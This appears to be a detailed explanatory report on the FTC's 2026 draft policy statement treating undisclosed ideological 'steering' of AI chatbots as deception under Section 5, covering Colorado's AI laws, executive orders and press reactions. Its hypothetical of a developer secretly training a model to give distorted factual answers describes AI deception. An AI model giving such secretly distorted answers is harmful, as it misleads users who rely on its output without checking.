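# Political reactions to the FTC's 2026 proposal on "woke AI" and accuracy, and Andrew Ferguson's September remarks on AI companies

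## What the FTC proposed in July 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US federal consumer protection and competition law. On 1 July 2026 it released a nine-page draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and gave the public until the end of the month to comment. The FTC argues in the draft that an AI company may be deceiving its customers, and so breaking federal law, if it secretly steers its system toward ideological aims, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Civil-rights organisations and several free-market and free-speech groups opposed the draft, so the reactions do not divide neatly by party.

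In the press release from the FTC (2026), chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers to write in about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". He said their answers would help the agency write a final policy that serves President Trump's goal of "expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence". The Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, published the full text of the proposal on 7 July.

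### An agency with two members

By law, the FTC has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. In March 2025 Trump removed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By July 2026 the only commissioners were Ferguson and one other Republican, and they approved the notice 2-0. No Democrat was left to write a dissent setting out the case against it.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, in *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), connects the vote with a Supreme Court decision on the removal of FTC commissioners. The firm reasons that commissioners whom a president can dismiss at will are likely to follow the president's priorities more closely. The president had requested the policy statement in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which directed the FTC to explain how its governing statute relates to state laws about AI output.

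### What a policy statement can and cannot do

In a policy statement, an agency explains how it interprets existing law and plans to enforce it. The statement creates no new legal duty, so the FTC would still have to bring a case and prove that a company had violated the FTC Act itself. Judges would not have to accept the agency's interpretation, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts interpret statutes for themselves.

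The FTC needs to issue a rule to impose a binding duty on a whole industry, and this kind of rule takes a long time. Sayyed (2026), who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, describes the procedure Congress set in Section 18 of the FTC Act in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*: advance notice, informal hearings, then review by the courts. Policy statements aren't binding, but companies pay attention to them because they are a fair guide to the cases an agency would like to bring.

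In *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), another law firm, BCLP, calls a policy statement the least binding tool the FTC has. The agency could have ordered AI companies to hand over information under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, opened a rulemaking, or filed a lawsuit. BCLP also finds it odd that the FTC sought public comment, because the agency issued its policy statements on Section 5 in 2022, on drug-patent listings in 2023 and on children's online privacy in 2026 without first showing the public a draft. The firm wonders whether the FTC was trying something new or wanted outside expertise, given reports that many staff had left its Office of Technology.

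### The three parts of the deception test

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Unfairness and deception are separate charges with separate tests. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. As Sayyed points out, the Commission takes no position on unfairness in the July proposal, so its argument depends entirely on deception.

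The FTC still uses the test for deception that it set out in a 1983 policy statement. The agency must identify a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, so a claim that would fool only the unusually gullible does not count. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, which means, in the wording that the free-market research centre ICLE quotes, likely to affect "the consumer's conduct or decision" about a product. The media-policy group Free Press (2026) notes that the agency does not have to show that the company actually fooled a customer.

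A company can fail this test by making a false implied claim, which is one that it does not state outright but that reasonable consumers take from its marketing or product. For example, a picture of oranges on a juice carton is a false implied claim if the juice contains none. Much of the July proposal depends on an implied claim about what AI systems are for.

### From the advertisement to the hidden aim

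The Commission begins by stating that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. It had already brought AI cases on ordinary grounds, against DoNotPay, which had advertised a chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and against Air AI, over a conversational tool that supposedly replaced customer-service staff. According to *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), written by lawyers at Covington for Inside Privacy, the earlier initiatives mostly concerned inflated claims about what an AI system could do, whereas the theory proposed in July concerns the objectives a maker builds into the system.

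The Commission says AI companies "have represented explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim at the best output that technology and resources allow. Its evidence comes from the marketing of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sayyed quotes some of the slogans, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". In *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the trade publication PPC Land also quotes Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".

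The Commission says the product itself implies the same promise, because people buy or use an AI system to solve a problem. By that reasoning, a company could make the promise without a slogan, just by offering a tool that answers questions.

The Commission also states in the draft that consumers "overwhelmingly trust" that a system is trying to answer the question they put to it (quoted in Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026). The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists the areas of life the Commission has in mind, including education, health, finance and personal relationships. The Commission cites a figure from Anthropic that users accept AI output without further checking more than 90 per cent of the time. It concludes from the marketing and this trust that consumers reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers,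 and have no reason to suspect answers "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives" (quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, 2026).

The Commission allows that users may expect a chatbot to "balance succinctness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and other objectives", in a passage Zweifel-Keegan quotes in *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Somebody who asks for a tall tale, for example, wants an inaccurate answer and should get one. The Commission also acknowledges that AI companies claim only to strive for complete accuracy and do not guarantee it. Accuracy is therefore the default unless the user asks for something else, and developers may not secretly depart from it.

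The Commission uses "steering" to mean designing an AI system to pursue aims other than those users request or reasonably expect. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the operative phrase concerns whether a company set out "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective".

The draft's best-known example is a developer who "surreptitiously" trains a model to give ideologically distorted answers to a factual question, in order to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the Commission would call this deception because the company replaces an otherwise correct output on its own initiative while still marketing the system as one that aims for the best possible answer. Under the three-part test, the marketing is the representation, and the hidden training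 makes it likely to mislead a reasonable user. The deception is material if users would have trusted the answer less or chosen another product had they known.

This example and nearly all the others are hypothetical. BCLP counts one actual enforcement case among them, the action over the customer-service tool, which was a conventional dispute about what a product could do.

### What falls outside the theory

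In a footnote, the Commission distinguishes steering from hallucinations, the engineers' term for false statements that AI systems sometimes present confidently. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty because its training left it with a bad guess, the error comes from the limits of the technology and does not by itself raise a Section 5 problem. A problem would arise if the developer had trained the chatbot to give a wrong year for political effect without telling anyone. The output could be the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to examine the design decision behind it.

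The Commission makes two further exceptions, also in a footnote. It writes that reasonable consumers would not expect a system to produce content that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment", the constitutional guarantee of free speech; the wording appears in the comment of the civil-liberties group ACLU (2026). A developer may therefore block such content without a special notice. Limits that a developer imposes for cybersecurity don't require a special notice either.

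Much of everyday AI development falls between these exceptions and the "historical injustices" example, including the training that makes a chatbot decline some requests and soften its tone on others. The Commission does not say exactly where the boundary is, and it concedes in another footnote that the line of what constitutes bias "may be difficult to draw".

The Commission applies the same test whether a company steers its system for profit, to shape public opinion, to calm a public row about politically sensitive answers, or to satisfy a state regulator. This follows from older deception law, under which misleading customers is deceptive even if the seller had a respectable reason. Sayyed, who rejects much else in the draft, calls the principle well settled.

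### Disclosure as the cure

Deception occurs when consumers expect one thing and get another. Under the July proposal, a company can avoid deception by changing either the product or what consumers expect of it. The proposal therefore does not ban any particular design, and a developer may prioritize fairness or a political outlook as long as users know.

According to the summary paragraph reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company would have to make clear that it is pursuing objectives "different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect".

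The Commission sets the bar for such a notice high:

- The notice must be clear and conspicuous. A line in the terms of service will not do.
- It must last. A company that shows the notice once and then moves it into the fine print has probably not done enough.
- It must actually change the impression that the marketing and the product create. A small correction does not cure a prominent misleading claim, just as an accurate paragraph further down the page does not rescue a misleading headline.
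- The required prominence rises with the surprise. The further a system departs from what people would assume about an AI tool, the more visible and persistent the notice has to be.

None of this is specific to AI. PPC Land compares it with the FTC's guidance for influencers, which treats a disclosure that a reasonable person would miss as no disclosure. Steptoe finds relatively little guidance in the draft on what a sufficient notice would look like on a chatbot's screen, beyond the warning that boilerplate is unlikely to suffice.

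### State law: no defence, and possibly no force

The Commission pays particular attention to steering done to comply with state law. Its example is the Colorado AI Act, a law on the use of AI in important decisions, which the state replaced with a narrower version in May 2026. The Commission writes that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". It is worried about liability for disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that falls harder on a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. If a developer can be liable when customers use its system in ways that produce such an effect, the Commission considers it "predictable" that the developer might suppress accuracy in favour of "so-called 'equity'". Zweifel-Keegan quotes the Commission as adding that the developer might then say nothing, to hide the loss of accuracy.

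Under the proposal, a company that misleads consumers cannot defend itself by citing the state law it was trying to obey, because Congress "did not provide state-law safe harbors" in the FTC Act.

The Commission's other conclusion is that Section 5 of the FTC Act preempts, or displaces, a state law that requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers, "to the extent it conflicts" with the federal scheme. The rest of the state law would stand. Congress sometimes writes preemption into a statute, but the FTC Act contains no express provision of that kind, so the Commission relies on conflict preemption, which courts infer when nobody could obey both laws or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. The Commission writes that a state law requiring such deception "obviously conflicts" with the purpose of Section 5, which is to protect consumers from deception.

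The July proposal does not itself strike down any state law, in Colorado or elsewhere. A court would first have to accept the Commission's argument, and many lawyers doubt that one would. Steptoe also thinks a company could obey both state and federal governments under the Commission's own disclosure standard by telling users, prominently and persistently, that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy they would otherwise expect.

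### "Woke AI" and the order of July 2025

Critics on the right call what the Commission describes "woke". The word began in African American English, meaning alert to racial injustice. American conservatives later turned it into a term of abuse for progressive politics in general, and some of them applied it to chatbots almost as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By that December, Elon Musk was warning that training AI to be "woke" was dangerous. The complaint reached a wider public in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War and Google suspended the model's ability to generate images of people.

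On 23 July 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in their joint *Comments* (2026), quote the order's list of objectionable ideas: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". A vendor can meet part of the neutrality requirement through disclosure, for instance by showing the government the standing instructions it gives its model.

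The Commission cites this order in the July proposal, and both documents use the language of truth, neutrality and hidden ideology. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz trace the pattern further back, to the dispute over whether social media platforms were quietly suppressing conservative views. Some state and federal proposals from that dispute also let companies set their own rules as long as they published them and applied them consistently.

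The legal basis is different, though. The government can choose what software it buys, much as any customer can. Even the three digital-rights groups, which want the FTC to withdraw its draft, accept that the 2025 order may well be lawful for the government's own purchases. Section 5 applies to what companies sell to everyone else.

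## The missed March deadline and what has happened to the proposal since

President Trump ordered the FTC to issue its policy statement by 11 March 2026. The agency released a draft on 1 July, 112 days late, and had not published a final version by early December. During the delay, Colorado repealed the law that Trump had complained about, so the FTC objected to its replacement instead.

### What the order told the FTC to do

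Executive Order 14365 followed two failed attempts in Congress to pass a ten-year moratorium the White House wanted on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from pending legislation. An attempt to add it to a defence spending bill did even worse, according to Kevin Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). Moriarty is a privacy lawyer who advised Lina Khan when she chaired the FTC.

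Because a president cannot displace state law simply by signing an order, Trump told federal agencies to look for grounds to do so in existing laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. Two White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and on a state's own use of AI.

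Section 7 gave the FTC chairman 90 days from 11 December 2025 to issue a policy statement on how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models. The statement also had to explain when that ban preempts "State laws that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

The second instruction assumes that such state laws exist and that the FTC Act preempts at least some of them. The order's one example is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results". On this reading, a developer would have to falsify an accurate answer because it led to worse outcomes for a protected group.

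Missing the deadline carried no legal penalty. Under the order's closing provisions, nobody can go to court to enforce it against the government.

### TechFreedom's letter of 10 March

The day before the deadline, the technology-policy group TechFreedom wrote to Ferguson and to Mark Meador, the other remaining commissioner, asking them to take public comment before issuing anything. In TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), Berin Szóka and Andy Jung argued that the agency had too little case law to summarise. The FTC's website listed thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI, and as far as the two lawyers could tell, none had ended in a decision on the merits. In its statements on unfairness in 1980 and deception in 1983, the Commission had drawn principles from settled law. A statement on AI could only give the agency's view of how those principles might apply.

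The letter also discussed how a supposedly non-binding document can pressure states. Szóka and Jung thought the White House expected states to give up enforcing their laws once they read that Section 5 preempted them. In response, they quoted Ferguson's 2024 dissent about franchise contracts, in which he objected to agencies that "announce de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". They added that a 1999 executive order on federalism calls for agencies to consult state officials before adopting policies that preempt state law, and that public comments would be an easy way to do it.

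TechFreedom also argued that seeking public comment would help the FTC in court. Courts give more weight to an agency's interpretation when the agency has considered the matter thoroughly, and judges have treated public comment as evidence of that. In 2010 a federal appeals court gave the FTC's reading of a statute "a reasonably high degree of deference", partly because the agency had asked for comments when it didn't have to. Comments would also make up slightly for the absence of a Democratic commissioner who could dissent.

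TechFreedom wanted the public to address two questions: which state laws, if any, require changes to truthful output, and when the FTC Act might preempt them. The FTC asked for comment in July, but Ferguson's invitation was about ideological steering and included neither question. *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), which TechFreedom filed on 31 July, cites both the March letter and the FTC's later request. There is no public evidence that the letter changed the agency's mind.

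### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's legislature passed the original law, SB 24-205, in 2024, to take effect on 1 February 2026. Industry objected, and attempts to amend the law stalled in the 2025 regular session. Governor Jared Polis called a special session that August. Bills stalled there too, so legislators delayed the law until 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

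Before the replacement arrived, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court on 9 April 2026 to have SB 24-205 declared unconstitutional. On 24 April the Justice Department filed to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law compelled AI developers to discriminate, in breach of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to PPC Land (2026). Unlike the argument in the July proposal, this one rested on the Constitution and did not need the FTC Act to preempt state law.

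Three days later the court temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, from enforcing the law. According to Arnold & Porter, the court stayed enforcement because the working group's bill was likely to supersede the law. The court did not rule on the constitutional claim.

The replacement, SB 26-189, passed the state House 57 to 6 on 9 May. It became law on 14 May, according to Inside Privacy, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 24-205 therefore never came into force.

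Both versions cover what Colorado calls consequential decisions, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. They also distinguish developers, who make a system, from deployers, who use it on the public. The table below draws on Arnold & Porter's comparison.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one | Automated tools that process personal data and materially influence a consequential decision |
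| Fields | Included legal services | Education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential government services |
| Discrimination | A specific duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" | No specific duty; existing state discrimination law applies |
| Deployers | Risk-management policy, impact assessment, some annual reviews, notice to consumers and an explanation of decisions | Notice to consumers; after an adverse outcome, access to personal data, correction of errors and human review |
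| Developers | Documentation that covered known or foreseeable discrimination risks and data governance | Documentation of intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, limitations and updates |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days' notice to fix the problem |

The new law is narrower overall, but it can also cover older scoring tools and rules-based software because its definition of technology does not depend on AI. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation.

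### Why the FTC objected to the replacement as well

Even after the repeal, the FTC specifically named Colorado's revised act, as the law firm Spencer Fane points out in *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). The agency acknowledged in a footnote that Colorado had "materially revised" its law, but had many of the same concerns about the new one.

Those concerns are about liability. SB 26-189 drops the special duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, but a developer can still be liable under Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act when a customer uses its system in a regulated decision. Suppose a bank screens loan applicants with a model that its developer built for that purpose, and the model rejects one protected group more often than others. If state law treats the result as discrimination, the developer may be liable for its share. The Commission, as quoted by Arnold & Porter, writes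 that this puts "pressure" on developers to "alter" their models' outputs.

The new law limits that liability in ways that weaken the argument. A developer is not responsible when a deployer uses the system for something the developer did not intend. When both are at fault, the law divides responsibility according to each one's part in the violation. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other.

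The law the FTC chose as its example also fits the order poorly. Trump asked about state laws that *require* changes to truthful output. SB 26-189 requires notices, documentation, correction of data and human review, none of which obliges a developer to make a model produce false output. Even the original law did not expressly require companies to embed ideological bias, as Moriarty notes, though it did require measures against discrimination. Pressure from possible lawsuits is weaker than a requirement, and the preemption passage in the July proposal covers state laws that require a company to deceive. A court could accept all of the Commission's reasoning about deception and still find that SB 26-189 does not require deception.

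The change also affects what the FTC is objecting to. Its target under SB 24-205 was a duty written specifically for AI, but liability under SB 26-189 comes from the state's general discrimination law, which applies to an employer's or lender's decisions whether or not a computer helped make them. If the resulting pressure on developers is enough to create a conflict with Section 5, other states' discrimination laws would seem to create one too.

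### What is known about the delay

The FTC has not publicly explained why it missed the deadline. Its press release of 1 July (FTC, 2026) mentions the December order and summarises the instruction about truthful output, but leaves out Trump's deadline for the statement. The request for public comment does not explain the delay, because the comment period opened only after the 112 days had passed.

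The FTC's two commissioners could act together, so a shortage of votes does not explain the missed deadline either. In April they approved the agency's strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 by 2-0. The FTC was also working on AI in that period. On 22 December 2025, eleven days after Trump signed the order, it set aside a 2024 settlement with Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool. PPC Land reports that the Commission cites this decision in the July proposal as a sign that it takes care not to burden innovation.

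Moriarty writes that when March passed without a statement, some observers assumed the FTC and the White House had agreed to drop the project. They reasoned that with the Colorado law repealed, a statement was no longer worth the legal trouble. Moriarty does not name these observers or cite evidence of such an agreement, and the July release showed that the project had not been dropped.

The timing also counts against this theory. Colorado did not repeal SB 24-205 until May, two months after the deadline, so the repeal can't be why the FTC missed it. At most, it could explain why people thought the silence in May and June was permanent. But the working group had been negotiating since the autumn of 2025, and the FTC may have wanted to see the result before publishing a complaint about a law that might soon disappear, though nobody at the agency has said so.

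The proposal discusses SB 26-189, so the FTC was still writing or revising it after that Colorado bill took shape in May. The FTC released the proposal on 1 July, the day after the original Colorado law would have taken effect.

### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

As of early December, the FTC had not published a final or revised version of its July proposal or announced a withdrawal. *Digital Policy Alert* (2026), a database that tracks technology regulation, lists the policy statement's stage after the comment deadline as "processing consultation". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still described it as a proposed statement on 19 August.

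The public had 30 days to comment from the draft's release, or 24 from its publication in the Federal Register on 7 July. The Federal Register entry shows 40 comments as of 26 July, five days before the deadline. The final number is certainly higher, since TechFreedom filed on the last day. The FTC also processes comments before posting them, so the public count can lag behind the number received.

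On a strict reading, the FTC has still not complied with the order, because Trump told the chairman to issue a policy statement and the agency has only proposed one. Ferguson himself described the final policy as still to come, and the FTC has not issued it almost nine months after the deadline. Moriarty treats the July proposal as compliance with the order, which is fair only as a description of its contents.

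No enforcement case appears to rest on the draft, although a party could cite it in a court filing without attracting much notice. An FTC investigation of AI companies became public in September, but it is not yet an enforcement case. PPC Land reported that when the draft came out, no federal court had ruled on whether Section 5 displaces a state law like Colorado's.

The FTC does not need a final statement to test its theory in court, but judging by its recent practice, it is more likely to bring narrower cases. Holland & Knight describes a "dual approach" under Trump's AI policy, in which the FTC has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. A case over undisclosed ideological aims would have to fit the second category, with the company's promise of accuracy as the false claim.

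The draft has already affected the advice lawyers give. The law firm Arnold & Porter tells developers to be ready to show that any change to a model's output had a legitimate, disclosed reason. For instance, a developer that adjusts a hiring tool to reduce unequal results would want a record of what it changed and what it told users. This is sensible whether or not the FTC finishes its statement.

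### Colorado's law approaches its start date

Colorado has meanwhile gone ahead with SB 26-189. The attorney general's office published interim draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries used the hearing to ask for changes, including more time to comply.

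The US Chamber of Commerce wanted the duties to begin no earlier than twelve months after the state publishes its final rules. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the Chamber that such a policy statement "does not bind future enforcement decisions" and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. Companies face the same difficulty with the FTC's draft, since it isn't safe to ignore even though they can't rely on it as a promise.

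As of 20 November, the start date had not changed, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) was still telling privacy professionals in *A view from DC* to prepare for 1 January.

It is less clear whether Colorado will be able to enforce the law on that day. PPC Land's timeline describes the April court order as covering SB 24-205 and "any amending legislation" until the state finishes its rules and the court decides the underlying case. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that xAI's suit was continuing and that enforcement was still suspended. That report comes from a small trade site. If it is right, companies would owe duties to Colorado consumers from January, but the only official who can enforce those duties would have to wait for a federal judge. The preemption argument would then have little immediate effect, because the court order would already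 be blocking enforcement.

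## How news outlets and commentators covered the proposal

Most news reports in July and August 2026 described the July proposal as a move against state AI laws, or against safeguards that prevent discrimination. The commentators who wrote about it at length opposed it. Searches turned up no endorsements from conservative news outlets. The one clear endorsement in the coverage came from a conservative legal group's comment to the FTC, which a reporter quoted in an article mostly about critics.

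### The first reports

*US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, a Reuters report from the afternoon of 1 July (Rozen and Godoy, 2026), presented the proposal as a threat to anti-discrimination measures. Rozen and Godoy wrote that companies could break the law by training chatbots to "avoid responses that discriminate against specific groups of people", and that complying with Colorado's law could also violate the FTC Act.

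The Reuters wording is broader than what the Commission wrote. The Commission objects to steering that a company hides from its users, but Rozen and Godoy mention neither that condition nor the option of disclosure. Suppose a hiring tool gives identical CVs a lower score when the name sounds foreign. The Reuters wording covers both a developer who fixes this and one who secretly alters accurate scores so that every group passes at the same rate. The first has trained the system to avoid discrimination and also made it a better judge of CVs, so it is hard to see who has been deceived. The second is much closer to the Commission's concern.

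The two reporters quoted no supporters or opponents and supplied the political context themselves. They called the proposal conservatives' latest attempt to use federal power against chatbots they consider biased. They also noted that Ferguson had used the FTC's authority in other cases addressing conservative grievances, including one against a transgender health nonprofit. Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. A day later, PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that Google had declined to comment.

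Reuters sells its reports to other outlets, so this framing spread widely. A music radio station in Terre Haute, Indiana, for example, carried the article on its website the same afternoon.

Legal and business publications focused more on what companies would have to do. The headline of Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* is a warning to companies that might cite state law as an excuse. PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, explained that following a state mandate could be deceptive if users did not know about the constraint. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) uses the word "undisclosed" in its opening sentence. Readers of these articles would learn that the FTC was objecting to secrecy, while readers of the Reuters report might not.

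### From state law to free speech

Stateline, a news service that covers state governments, focused on the conflict between Washington and the states. Its reporter Robbie Sequeira asked the FTC whether it thought any state or city laws currently violated federal law, but the agency did not answer. TechFreedom had wanted the FTC to ask the public much the same question in March.

Sequeira also reported in Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that Colorado had already repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination. This is correct, but readers could wrongly infer that the FTC had overlooked the repeal.

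Sequeira interviewed two people who disagreed about how much the proposal mattered. Tyler Thompson, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Denver, called it "huge news" that a company might face a deceptive-practices claim over how it tunes a model. He expected states to turn to narrower subjects with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes and children's safety. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant who had submitted a comment to the FTC, thought the real effect would be "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". He also saw some irony in the federal government trying to decide what counts as neutral output, since that raises its own free-speech problems.

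Coverage focused mainly on free speech after the comment period closed on 31 July. Broadband Breakfast's 3 August trade report, *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026), opens with opponents who called the proposal an unconstitutional regulation of speech.

The fullest news report is Derek Johnson's August article for CyberScoop, *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. Johnson counted more than 300 comments, far above the 40 that the Federal Register showed in late July, and wrote that most were critical. He found opponents "on all sides of the political spectrum". Their most common concern was that this White House, or a later one, could use the precedent to reshape AI systems to fit its own politics.

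Johnson quoted critics from the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, both free-market think tanks, along with supporters of stronger rules. He also interviewed Leah Siskind, a former White House digital official who now studies AI at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank focused on national security. She researches authoritarian governments' efforts to plant propaganda where AI developers will collect it as training data. She thinks it is worth debating whether companies must protect users from such manipulation, but that the FTC is "not addressing that at all".

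Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, took a middle position. According to CyberScoop, they agreed that companies must not "falsify facts in the name of fairness", but asked the FTC how it would make sure companies could still work to prevent discrimination and stereotypes.

Johnson is less reliable on the law than on the comments. He wrote that the FTC might treat ideological bias as an "unfair and deceptive practice", but the Commission's theory concerns only deception, and he did not explain that disclosure could avoid that deception. He also wrote that Colorado's law required risk assessments and "bias audits" that legislators were trying to delay, but the legislature had already replaced that law in May.

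### What conservative outlets published

Searches for articles from July and August found no coverage of the proposal by Fox News, the New York Post, Breitbart, the Daily Caller or Townhall, though they could have missed a short item or a television segment. The searches did not include the Washington Examiner or The Federalist, which may have covered the proposal and even welcomed it.

There is no obvious reason for the lack of coverage. Moriarty points out that the FTC released the draft just before the Independence Day weekend, a poor time to get attention. But the timing was the same for Reuters, and the comment deadline gave editors a second occasion to write about the proposal. Townhall was willing to cover Ferguson and AI. At the end of September it ran *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) and *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation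 Into Top AI Firms* (Bolt, 2026), though these were about his later remarks and the investigation.

Conservative media critics had been urging Ferguson to act against slanted technology well before July. In August 2025, NewsBusters' *MRC Warns Trump Admin* reported on a letter to him from David Bozell, president of the Media Research Center (MRC), the conservative watchdog group that runs NewsBusters. Bozell objected to OpenAI's contracts with news publishers, arguing that they limit competition and reinforce one ideological perspective in what AI systems produce. Using political ratings from the company AllSides, the MRC counted at least 21 OpenAI deals with left-leaning outlets and two with right-leaning ones, Fox News and the New York Post. Bozell's complaint concerns the material that goes into a chatbot, whereas the July proposal concerns what a developer deliberately does and conceals.

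In February 2026, Ferguson wrote to Apple about how its Apple News app selects articles, relying on studies in which the MRC accused the app of excluding conservative outlets. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that Bozell approved, saying Ferguson was "asking the right question". Bozell said Apple presents the app as neutral, but "the data tells a different story". The reasoning resembles that of the July proposal, since in both cases a company supposedly promises neutrality and secretly delivers something else.

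Not everyone who addressed conservatives agreed with Bozell. RealClearMarkets' March opinion article *The Trump FCC's Harassment of Apple Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026), which is about Ferguson's FTC despite its title, warns conservatives that a future Democratic chair could use the same precedent against conservative news sites. It also disputes two of Ferguson's assumptions, that readers cannot recognise a left-wing selection of news and that they have nowhere else to go. Both objections apply to chatbots too, although a slant may be harder to notice in a single generated answer than in a list of headlines from named newspapers.

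Judging from these articles, the MRC would probably like the July proposal and some market-minded conservatives probably would not, but none of the articles is about the proposal. America First Legal, a group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, explicitly endorsed it. CyberScoop reported that the group urged the FTC to adopt the policy "in full". The group argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had programmed their models to treat progressive values as neutral, and that customers would not expect this from the companies' advertising.

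### Truthout's account

Truthout is a left-wing nonprofit news site that asks its readers to support "movement journalism". Mike Ludwig's article of 4 August 2026, *Trump’s Federal Trade Commission Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech*, combines reporting with open advocacy. Ludwig interviewed one of his sources and quoted the proposal, but also called Elon Musk a "tech oligarch" and wrote of "fascist trolls".

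Ludwig begins with xAI's lawsuit over a Minnesota law against nude deepfakes, which a federal judge had just refused to block. He treats the lawsuit as part of Musk's campaign against state regulation and "woke AI". It is only loosely connected to the FTC's proposal, because a ban on fake nude images has little to do with whether a chatbot's answers are accurate. Ludwig does not mention xAI's suit against Colorado over the law the FTC chose as its example.

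Ludwig's main source is Shilpa Jindia, policy counsel at the media-policy group Free Press. He interviewed her and quoted a statement she gave on 3 August, the day the group published *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026). Jindia told him that the proposal continues the campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) that Trump began with an order on his first day in office. She believes the administration wants companies to suppress viewpoints it dislikes and "truth it wants to deny". She considers the phrase "historical injustices" a thinly veiled reference to the Black and Indigenous history that the administration has tried to remove from the federal government.

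There is some evidence for this reading, since the Commission cites Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which objects to critical race theory by name. Ludwig goes further, reporting critics' claim that the policy could coerce companies into "promoting white nationalist narratives". He gives no example of a company that has changed its model in that direction or of an official who has asked for it, so this fear remains speculative.

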